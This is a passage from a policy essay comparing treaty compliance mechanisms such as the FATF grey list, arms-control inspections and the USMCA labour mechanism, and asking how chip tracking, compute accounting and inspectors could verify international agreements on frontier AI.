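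Restricting access to a market puts pressure on a government only if its companies want to use that market. The FAA's downgrade seems to have done Thailand little harm. ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025) reports that Thai Airways had dropped its loss-making US flights shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume them when the rating improved. The ICAO warning was more urgent because Japan and South Korea, much more important destinations for Thai airlines, restricted new Thai flights in 2015. This may help explain why Thailand satisfied ICAO within about two years but took seven more to satisfy the FAA.

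### How a financial "grey list" works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989, and it is not based on a treaty. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which ministers approved, commits members to implementing the standards fully and undergoing peer reviews, which FATF publishes. Regional bodies review most other countries in the same way.

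Experts from other countries check whether a government has the right laws and whether those laws work, for example whether prosecutors ever bring money laundering cases. In the current round of reviews, countries receive a list of actions to complete within three years, according to FATF (2025). If a country has serious weaknesses and doesn't fix them in time, FATF can agree an action plan with its government and put the country on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Reviewers visit the country before FATF removes it from the list.

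Bulgaria agreed to its plan in October 2023. In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete, and on 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). That left 18 jurisdictions on the list. FATF also has a blacklist of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and it calls for countermeasures against the first two.

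The grey list carries no formal penalty. FATF (2026) does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to listed countries, and it warns them against cutting off whole groups of customers. But banks must also satisfy their own regulators, so a bank that keeps customers in a listed country may have to spend more on checks and may decide the business isn't worth it. Investors can also treat the listing as a sign of risk.

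*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimates that gray-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. The estimate uses data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, with both inflows and GDP measured by quarter. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, it implies losing about $1.9 billion in inflows a quarter around the time of listing.

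The effect of listing is hard to isolate because weak institutions can both get a country listed and discourage investors. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and US interest rates. They used an algorithm to select those that best predicted either capital inflows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant. This method can't correct for factors that none of the variables capture. Listings also made up only about 0.7% of the observations, and the estimated effect on capital inflows ranged from 4.8% to 8.2% of GDP depending on how many quarters they counted as part of the listing event.

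*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. It tries to isolate what the formal listing adds after banks have already reacted to the review, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. The 2026 estimate is probably a better guide to the effect of publication itself. Even this smaller effect is a large cost for a list that imposes no legal restrictions.

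### Who bears the cost of the grey list?

The main objection is that the list hurts poor countries most. In February 2025 more than half of the listed countries were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), although FATF had recently added several European ones. FATF has also listed its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But many poor governments lack the staff to meet the standards. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received a low effectiveness rating (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

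FATF changed its criteria in response. Under the rules FATF (2024) announced, it gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It leaves out the least developed countries unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and any it does review can have two years to make progress before it decides whether to list them. FATF expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the next round.

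The harm can also outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital flows recovered only 40% to 70% of their losses after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The people affected include migrants sending money home and charities paying local staff, few of whom can influence their government's policies.

Further economic pressure also can't do much to make a government comply when it lacks control of its own territory, as in Haiti. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and has missed every deadline in its plan, although FATF acknowledges its efforts during a severe security crisis.

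The list's effect on crime is less clear. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern financial flows and do not show whether money laundering fell. They also cite a 2025 study in which Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that developing countries can get stuck in cycles of superficial compliance. A government under pressure may pass the laws reviewers expect and open more investigations while criminals carry on much as before. The grey list is therefore good evidence that, even without a treaty, publicity can put financial pressure on governments, but weaker evidence that this pressure produces the intended result.

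### Which of these conditions does frontier AI have?

The ozone, aviation and financial systems all have duties that outsiders can assess. Training compute for frontier AI can be counted in roughly the same way as tonnes of CFCs, but it is a poorer measure of harm because two models trained with the same compute can have very different capabilities, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it.

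An AI agreement could borrow more from aviation by auditing governments instead of models. Auditors could check whether a country has a regulator that can demand companies' records, enough people qualified to test models, and a legal duty to report incidents. They could check much of this using laws and staff lists, without seeing any company's model weights. The United States would probably fail the incident-reporting check today, because it has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Such an audit could not show whether a particular laboratory was hiding a dangerous model, just as ICAO's audits don't show whether a particular aircraft is safe.

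Outsiders can collect much less data about frontier AI than about ozone-depleting chemicals. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii can detect a change in emissions from the other side of the Pacific. A training run leaves no such trace, and although satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, they don't show what its operator is training there. Foreign experts can test a model themselves only after its release.

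Control over market access is the condition that frontier AI comes closest to meeting. A few companies design the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the chips' smallest features, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Governments that controlled this supply could block chip sales to countries outside an agreement, as the ozone parties did with CFCs. They would also need some way to track the chips, since smugglers could otherwise resell them.

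Chips would give the agreement less leverage over the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. China is building its own chip industry, and a long embargo would give it more reason to do so. The United States is one of the countries that control the supply. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, could in theory restrict American access, but all three depend on the United States for technology and military protection. An embargo also wouldn't affect models a country had already trained. Finally, a country could end the ozone trade ban against it by joining the agreement. A chip embargo would need to offer the same way out, which current US restrictions on China do not.

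Financial rules are also hard to enforce against powerful countries. In October 2026 FATF adopted its latest peer review of the United States, for publication in December. Even a very critical review would probably not make foreign banks give up dollars, whereas a bank can stop serving Haiti at little cost.

Aid would also work differently than it did for ozone. Smaller countries might accept audits in return for testing expertise or access to computing power, but the American and Chinese governments don't need money to supervise their AI companies. Neither government has an obvious reason to report its own noncompliance, as Russia did in 1995.

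A grey list for AI oversight could begin without a treaty or every country's consent, as FATF did. Cloud companies, insurers and business customers might then scrutinise models from countries with weak supervision more closely. The list would need to focus on countries that host major developers or large data centres. Otherwise it could repeat FATF's early mistake and mostly penalise poor countries that have no frontier AI to supervise.

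## Do stronger mechanisms produce more compliance?

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. The threat of inspection may have deterred governments from violating the convention, or they may have realised that nobody would dare to request one and ignored the procedure. Both explanations are consistent with there being no inspections, so the lack of inspections alone can't show whether the mechanism works.

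### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a government decides whether to break an agreement purely by comparing what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. It commits the breach if:

gain > D × B × S × P

The expected penalty for a breach is D × B × S × P. D is the chance that other states detect the breach, B is the chance that one of them then brings a case, S is the chance that the case succeeds, and P is the penalty, measured in the same units as the gain.

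The table applies this to 20 states that each decide once a year whether to commit a breach. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Gain | D | B | S | P | Expected penalty | Do the states breach? | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mechanism | 10 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 50 | 32.4 | No | 0 |
| Useless mechanism | 10 | 30% | 2% | 30% | 50 | 0.09 | Yes, all 20 | About 0.1 |
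| Middling mechanism | 10 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50 | 9 | Yes, all 20 | 6 |
| Useless mechanism, easy promise | 0 | 30% | 2% | 30% | 50 | 0.09 | No | 0 |

The useless mechanism would produce about one case every eight years, so an observer could easily mistake it for the strong one, which also produces few cases. The middling mechanism would produce the most cases, because it is good enough for accusers to use but not quite good enough to deter anyone. A rise in cases can therefore mean that a mechanism is improving. If a promise is so easy to keep that nobody gains by breaking it, states keep it however strong or weak the mechanism is.

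Because the factors multiply, one very small factor can keep the expected penalty low even when the others are large. If the parties to the useless mechanism raised the penalty tenfold, the expected penalty would be only 0.9. They would need a penalty of more than 5,500 to deter a gain of 10. Raising the chance of a case from 2% to 90% would help more, but the expected penalty would be only about 4, so the parties would also have to improve detection or the chance of winning.

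An enforcement mechanism that is never used may be deterring breaches, or it may be useless. To find out which, we have to look for breaches that came to light in other ways. Deterrence can't explain why nobody took the secret Soviet biological weapons programme to the Security Council, or why nobody requested a challenge inspection in Syria. For most other parties to the two treaties, there is no good evidence of a breach, and it is hard to know whether the treaties deterred them or they never wanted the weapons.

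The model is crude because it treats a government as a single calculating person and ignores the possibility that a tribunal will punish an innocent state. It also doesn't explain why governments so often agree to mechanisms with a low expected penalty. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman argues that a mandatory dispute clause makes compliance more likely by making a breach more damaging to the violator, but also imposes a joint loss on the parties if a breach happens anyway. For example, a government that punishes a violation with tariffs makes its own consumers pay more. He argues that such clauses are the exception in international agreements because states have to weigh the extra compliance against that loss.

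### Managing breaches or punishing them

Scholars of international law have debated since the early 1990s whether penalties do much to make states comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes are the best-known defenders of what their critics call the managerial view. They hold that states usually comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. When a state falls short, they argue, the usual reasons are that the treaty is ambiguous, that the state lacks the capacity to comply, or that social or economic conditions have changed beyond its control. They therefore recommend clarifying the rule, providing money or technical help, and making each party's conduct more visible to the others.

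The managerial view also includes practical objections to penalties. Only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and sanctions work best against weak countries, which makes them look illegitimate. Retaliation can set off further retaliation and do more harm than the original breach. Two cases fit this view well. Russia stopped producing CFCs late, with financial help from other governments, and the two parties to the ABM Treaty settled complaints by agreeing on definitions.

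Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but dispute what it implies. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They may therefore comply because most treaties require little more than what states would have done anyway. This is a selection problem, because existing treaties are not a representative sample of those that states might have made.

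The article illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, so she should also consider how difficult the pieces are. Comparing treaties similarly requires considering what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which they measure by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

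They then use a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and could agree to lower them. Each country would like to keep its own tariffs high while the other cuts, and as the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. If one country cheats, the other stops cooperating for a number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two such periods. Under their assumptions, including a 5% interest rate, even a threat to end cooperation forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but deeper agreements need heavier penalties whenever each side gains by cheating.

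The historical evidence in the article is more mixed. The SALT II agreement of 1979 was an easy promise because it limited some American and Soviet weapons but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, roughly what both sides already planned. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons without any formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the arms agreements of that period may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet political system was changing. This is only partly convincing for a treaty signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty's later history fits their view better. The United States accused Russia of violating it from 2014, years of complaints did not change Russia's behaviour, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

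The article also questions whether the Montreal Protocol was a deep agreement, citing economists who argued that the protocol mostly wrote down cuts in CFCs that the polluting countries were already prepared to make. If so, its success is weaker evidence for the power of aid and trade rules than its admirers think. But these economists' studies date from 1994, before developing countries had to phase out CFCs. Those countries probably would not have closed their factories so soon without the Multilateral Fund's money.

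Some violations are also hard to describe as administrative failures. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Both navies understood the rule, and both governments could have built smaller ships. Better transparency would have exposed more of these violations, but the other parties would still have had to decide how to respond.

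World trade rules seem to be the strongest case for the enforcement view. As governments accepted deeper commitments in the talks that created the WTO, they also made penalties easier to impose. Under the earlier system, a government could block a ruling against it, and the members had authorised sanctions only once. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger procedure.

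The two sides disagree partly because they are thinking of different agreements. If smaller states failed to meet a duty to report AI incidents, it might mostly be because they wanted to comply but couldn't, as the managerial view describes. A limit on training that stopped a leading developer from releasing a more capable model would create a much stronger temptation not to comply, even for a country that could, which is the problem the enforcement view describes.

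Treaties may change behaviour even when the countries that join were already more likely to comply. The political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries which accepted an IMF commitment to keep foreign payments free of restrictions mostly honoured it. Jana von Stein responded that the commitment mainly screened for countries that were already more likely to do so. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, argues that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may join because compliance looks manageable and later find that having joined makes it harder to reverse course. The reply also disputes von Stein's statistical method, so the size of each effect remains uncertain.

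### What large samples of treaties show

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied which international agreements contain dispute procedures. For *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (2007), she took a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that about half had such procedures. Her later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), reports that fewer than a third of environmental agreements have them, and about twice that share of human rights agreements.

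Koremenos argues that drafters include dispute provisions when the problem calls for them, for example when each party has a strong incentive to cheat. On this view, leaving them out doesn't necessarily mean that the drafters don't take the agreement seriously. An agreement on common technical standards may not need a court, because a country that departs from the standard mostly harms itself. In a 2014 paper, Koremenos adds that an agreement without formal inducements to comply isn't necessarily powerless, since enforcement can also happen outside it.

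Her argument fits the economic logic of treaty design better than it fits human rights treaties. No state used the procedures in UN human rights treaties for complaints against other states until 2018, so governments may sometimes include a dispute clause because they expect nobody to invoke it. Counting clauses therefore doesn't show how much enforcement the drafters expected.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of whether treaties achieve their aims. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality evaluations. The review covered treaties with more than two parties, and co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International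 Treaties Work?* that the team had analysed 53 such treaties.

The studies measured very different outcomes, such as child labour and migration, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. For example, an effect of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5 has a Z-statistic of 4. An effect of 20 points with a standard error of 10 has a Z-statistic of only 2, because the estimate is much less certain. This makes the studies comparable, but a higher Z-statistic doesn't always mean that a treaty made a larger difference to people's lives.

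Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefits overall. For these five fields, the researchers compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that only enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results.

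This finding supports the enforcement view and matches the poor record of information requests and consultations against unwilling states. But it is a correlation, and governments that agreed to enforcement may have been more committed from the start or chosen promises that were easier to keep. The brief acknowledges that many treaties have either not worked or "been insufficiently studied". It still concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

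The result for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child shows how difficult these evaluations are. The review associated the convention with more harmful effects than any other treaty, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. This could explain the result, but almost every country joined the convention within a few years, so researchers have very few non-members to compare with members.

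The review also found larger effects when studies measured change from the signing of a treaty rather than from its ratification or entry into force. The review interprets this as a sign that negotiation and persuasion matter more than the later legal process, which is closer to the managerial view. Another possibility is that governments sign treaties when they are already changing their policies. Larger negotiating forums were associated with smaller effects, perhaps because each additional government can ask for a weaker text.

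### Labour rights in trade agreements

Trade agreements offer a closer comparison, because several protect similar labour rights with very different mechanisms.

| | US–Guatemala case | EU–South Korea case | US–Mexico rapid response mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | A government | A government | One factory or other workplace at a time |
| Who can prompt a case? | Unions could petition, but the US government decided | The EU | Anyone can petition; the US government decides |
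| Number of cases | One | One | 51 by late October 2026 |
| Duration | Nine years | About two years | Often two to ten months, sometimes longer |
| Possible penalty | A fine or loss of trade benefits | None | Tariffs or blocked goods from that workplace |
| Outcome | The United States lost | South Korea lost in part and changed its law | Many workers reinstated; fewer new union contracts |

**Guatemala.** The trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic required each government to enforce its labour laws. In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its laws. The two governments spent some of the following years on an enforcement plan, but the plan did not satisfy the United States. In June 2017 an arbitration panel ruled against the United States.

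The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting workers at several workplaces. But the agreement prohibited only a "sustained or recurring" failure "in a manner affecting trade", and the panel found that the United States had not proved this. There was no appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) reports that only four labour claims had gone ahead under the agreement, including the one against Guatemala. The mechanism was formally strong, since the obligation was binding and a penalty was available. The weak factor in the model was S, the chance of success, because the accuser had to prove an effect on trade as well as the mistreatment of workers.

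**South Korea.** The EU's trade agreement with South Korea has no trade penalties for labour violations. In December 2018 the EU complained that Korean law excluded some people, including dismissed and self-employed workers, from unions. It also argued that South Korea had done too little to ratify basic conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. In January 2021 a panel of experts upheld much of the complaint about union law but decided that South Korea had done enough towards ratification. Unlike the Guatemala panel, this panel did not require proof that the violations affected trade.

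South Korea amended its union law while the case was under way and ratified three more ILO conventions in April 2021. Nobody had threatened a penalty, so this result fits the managerial view. But even before the EU complained, President Moon Jae-in had promised voters that South Korea would ratify the conventions. The panel probably strengthened a government that already wanted reform, and the same procedure might have achieved little against one that opposed it.

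**Mexico.** The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) of 2020 has a general labour chapter like the one in the Guatemala case, but it presumes that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise (Congressional Research Service, *USMCA*, 2026). The agreement also has a new procedure for individual workplaces, the rapid response mechanism, which covers only the right to organise and bargain collectively. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen, 2024) describes this mechanism as a response to one problem, labour rights for Mexican workers.

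A case usually starts with a petition from a union. A US government committee has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the United States asks Mexico to review the workplace, and Mexico has 45 days from that request to investigate and try to fix the problem. The two governments consult for ten days on a remedy. If they still disagree, the United States can ask for a panel of labour experts. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits or impose penalties on the workplace's goods, and after repeated violations it can bar those goods from entry.

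A company can come under pressure before anyone has found a violation. According to IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights*, in October 2026 the United States asked Mexico to review Carolina Performance Fabrics, which makes textiles for cars, and suspended the final customs settlement for its goods. The goods could still enter the United States, but the importer could not be sure how much duty it would owe.

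The US Trade Representative had counted 51 cases by 28 October 2026, according to Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's August figure of about 40 was probably out of date, since Infobae's *México, el único “acusado” del T-MEC* (2026) had already counted 48 by 19 July. Only about six had reached a panel.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases* gives dates for both the request to Mexico and the announced resolution in 14 cases. These took between 54 and 314 days, with a median of about eleven weeks. The list is incomplete and leaves out many difficult cases, so the true median is probably longer. Wallace (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that the two governments announced remedies at four workplaces in February 2026, and that one of the petitions dated from October 2024. That process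 lasted more than fifteen months, which is slow for a mechanism called "rapid" but still much faster than the Guatemala case.

A contested case can also move fairly quickly. The first case to reach a panel decision concerned the San Martín mine, which had resumed operations during a strike. Unions filed their petition in May 2023, and the panel ruled in April 2024 that the alleged violations were outside the mechanism's scope, according to Mondaq's *Mexico Prevails In First USMCA RRM Panel Decision* (2024). The United States lost this case on a legal technicality too, but less than a year after the petition.

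Individual workers have received substantial help. At one factory, at least 154 dismissed workers received more than $600,000 in back pay, plus severance, according to the USTR (2024). At a General Motors plant in Silao with about 6,500 employees, workers used the mechanism to get a fair vote on their contract. They then formed an independent union, which negotiated an 8.5% wage increase.

The broader results are more modest. Rethink Trade, an advocacy group that wants a stronger mechanism, reviewed the 32 cases concluded by mid-2025. Nearly two-thirds led to the reinstatement of workers dismissed for union activity, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025). Workers gained a new union or a new or revised contract in only 11 of the 32, Brookings reports, and such gains have become less common since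 2023. Two cases at the VU Manufacturas car parts plant ended with the company closing it.

The US government estimated that about 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025. That is less than 1% of Mexico's more than five million manufacturing workers. Other companies may have treated unions better to avoid a case, as seems to have happened at a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí, but Brookings finds no sign of this in wages across the economy. The number of cases also doesn't measure how common violations are, because unions may file more petitions as they learn how the procedure works.

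Several design choices help explain why this mechanism has been used so much more than the older labour chapters. Workers see violations themselves, so detection doesn't depend on foreign inspectors. A union can start the process without persuading its own government to accuse another. The penalty falls on one company, so the US government can bring a case without risking its entire trade relationship with Mexico. Each early step also has a deadline, although the governments have not always met it.

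### Why such comparisons can mislead

The labour mechanism was also aimed almost entirely at Mexico, and all of its cases concern workplaces there. The United States can be the target in theory, but only for a workplace already under an enforced order from its own National Labor Relations Board. A Mexican labour lawyer, Eduardo Guerrero Hernández, called the arrangement inequitable in an interview with Infobae. Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States, so it had much more to lose by refusing the terms than a country with other large export markets would.

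Mexico was changing its own law at the same time, with 2019 reforms that gave workers a secret vote on union contracts and created new labour courts. The vote at Silao would not have happened without these reforms, but the old unions might have kept control of it if the US had not applied pressure. The effects of the mechanism, the reforms and US economic power therefore can't be separated in Mexico's results.

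Weapons treaties are similarly hard to compare. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and a much better record than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, but this does not prove that inspection caused the difference. Governments considered many chemical stockpiles outdated and expensive to store. Chemical stockpiles are also easier to count than microbes, which a laboratory can destroy and grow again. States may have accepted inspections for chemical weapons partly because they were more practical than inspections for biological weapons.

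Better detection also distorts the comparison. Investigators have named Syria as a user of chemical weapons in several reports, while the biological weapons treaty has no investigators to make similar findings. Counting only proven violations would make the treaty with the stronger mechanism look less successful.

Selection can bias comparisons of compliance under strong and weak mechanisms in either direction. Governments may accept strong mechanisms mainly where compliance is easy, as Downs and colleagues' argument suggests, in which case a simple comparison overstates their effect. If drafters instead add them mainly where the temptation to cheat is strong, as Koremenos argues, the comparison understates it.

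A better test would change the mechanism but keep the states and the promise the same. The WTO comes close, because its appeal court has been unable to decide cases since 2019, so the tariff rules stayed the same but became harder to enforce. But the US government that blocked appointments to the court was also turning against the trade rules themselves, so we can't attribute its later tariffs to the weaker court alone.

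Unequal power is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce for frontier AI. The United States could make access to its market depend on how Mexican factories treated their workers, and Mexico had few ways to make similar demands. Smaller countries that need American or Chinese AI technology might accept such an arrangement. The United States and China would each expect its own companies to be exempt unless the other country's companies were covered too.

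## Could safeguards of this kind be built for frontier AI?

The United States and China are unlikely to limit their own AI companies unless each can check the other's. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can measure materials and seal doors, but an AI model is a computer file, and a visitor to a data centre can't see whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Most proposals for AI inspection therefore start with the chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to make.

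### What would inspectors check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task much as nuclear inspectors do. For declared activity, inspectors have to confirm that a model came from the training its developer described and that its test results are genuine. They also have to rule out undeclared activity in known data centres and the existence of hidden ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so most universities and small companies would not be inspected.

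Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips right away if governments let them into data centres. Cameras would then show whether anyone removed chips. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it signals and timing its replies, because the delay limits how far away the chip can be. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

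Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many sites. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find, and some may have changed hands several times.

A limit on training compute requires something like the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their material. The operator logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run.

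A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each able to perform about 990 trillion operations a second, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours at half capacity. To rule out one such run in a 30-day month, inspectors would need to account for more than 92% of the chip time. The same data centre would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A higher limit is therefore easier to verify, but it permits more capable models.

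Inspectors could check the log by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer users. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a link to the outside that is fast enough to send text but too slow to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

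A government that wants to test another country's model needs to know that it is testing the right model and that the test won't expose either side's secrets. The test could run in a secure area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government.

The tests are also unreliable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably not much help to a terrorist, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because making a weapon also takes practical skill.

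Better algorithms let developers build a given model with less computing power, so some proposals would also restrict research. Research is the hardest activity to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. It suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring scientific publications as the IAEA does, and searching premises under international warrants. An international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance might approve the warrants.

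### How much of this works today?

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect evidence. Three use equipment:

- Security features inside a chip could log its activity. They offer the most detail, but governments would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip.
- Network taps could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions would fit existing chips.
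- Sensors could measure power use, for example, to estimate whether the declared work adds up to the total.

The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these methods with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. The equipment could give firmer evidence, but a determined government could probably get around it until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a device that had survived an attack.

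*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements into five families and estimates which ones states could verify.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
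| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | Contributing to an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to a computing emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

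States can therefore already verify the less demanding agreements, but not a limit on training. Harack and colleagues were deliberately pessimistic in assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that an agreement may have to cover. One of their schemes would put purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and check the results in a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

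Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. Although most of the methods they examined require years of research, they think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if the need arose very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. The two reports differ mainly in how much access they expect governments to allow. Verification can start with cameras and chip counts if a government admits inspectors to its data centres, but otherwise it will have to wait for equipment that protects the government's secrets.

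On 24 November 2026, researchers from the United States, China and other countries published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They group verification methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They write that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. The paper does not commit either government, but it shows that specialists from both countries can agree on how to make promises about AI checkable, which negotiators would otherwise have to work out themselves.

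### Who would send the inspectors?

Under the 1987 U.S.-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international organisation 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used such inspectors 47.4% of the time. This makes sense because mutual visits are easier to arrange between two states than among a hundred, and an accused state will find it harder to dismiss an organisation's findings as political than another state's.

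Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate, though by their figures more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no international inspectorate. An agreement between only the United States and China could follow the bilateral pattern, with each country sending inspectors to the other's data centres.

International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. This doesn't prove that the type of inspector made the difference, since the nuclear agency may monitor remotely mainly because it watches the same plants for decades. But AI data centres also run continuously, so an occasional visit would reveal little about them.

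The ten clauses that protected satellites and other national intelligence methods from interference, and the seven that banned concealment, were all in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest adding such protection to a multilateral AI treaty.

One proposal is a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and any data that developers volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere. The network's data would also trigger inspections automatically, instead of relying on governments to accuse one another. The proposal is modelled on the organisation for the treaty banning nuclear tests, which has a monitoring system of 337 facilities.

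Stations abroad can detect a nuclear test, as they can CFCs, but much of the data for an AI monitoring network would come from the country under suspicion, and China's main electricity companies are state-owned. False alarms would be another problem. If the network took monthly readings from 500 data centres and 1% of the readings were false alarms, they would lead to 60 needless inspections a year. The operators would soon ask for a higher threshold for inspections, which would make real violations easier to hide.

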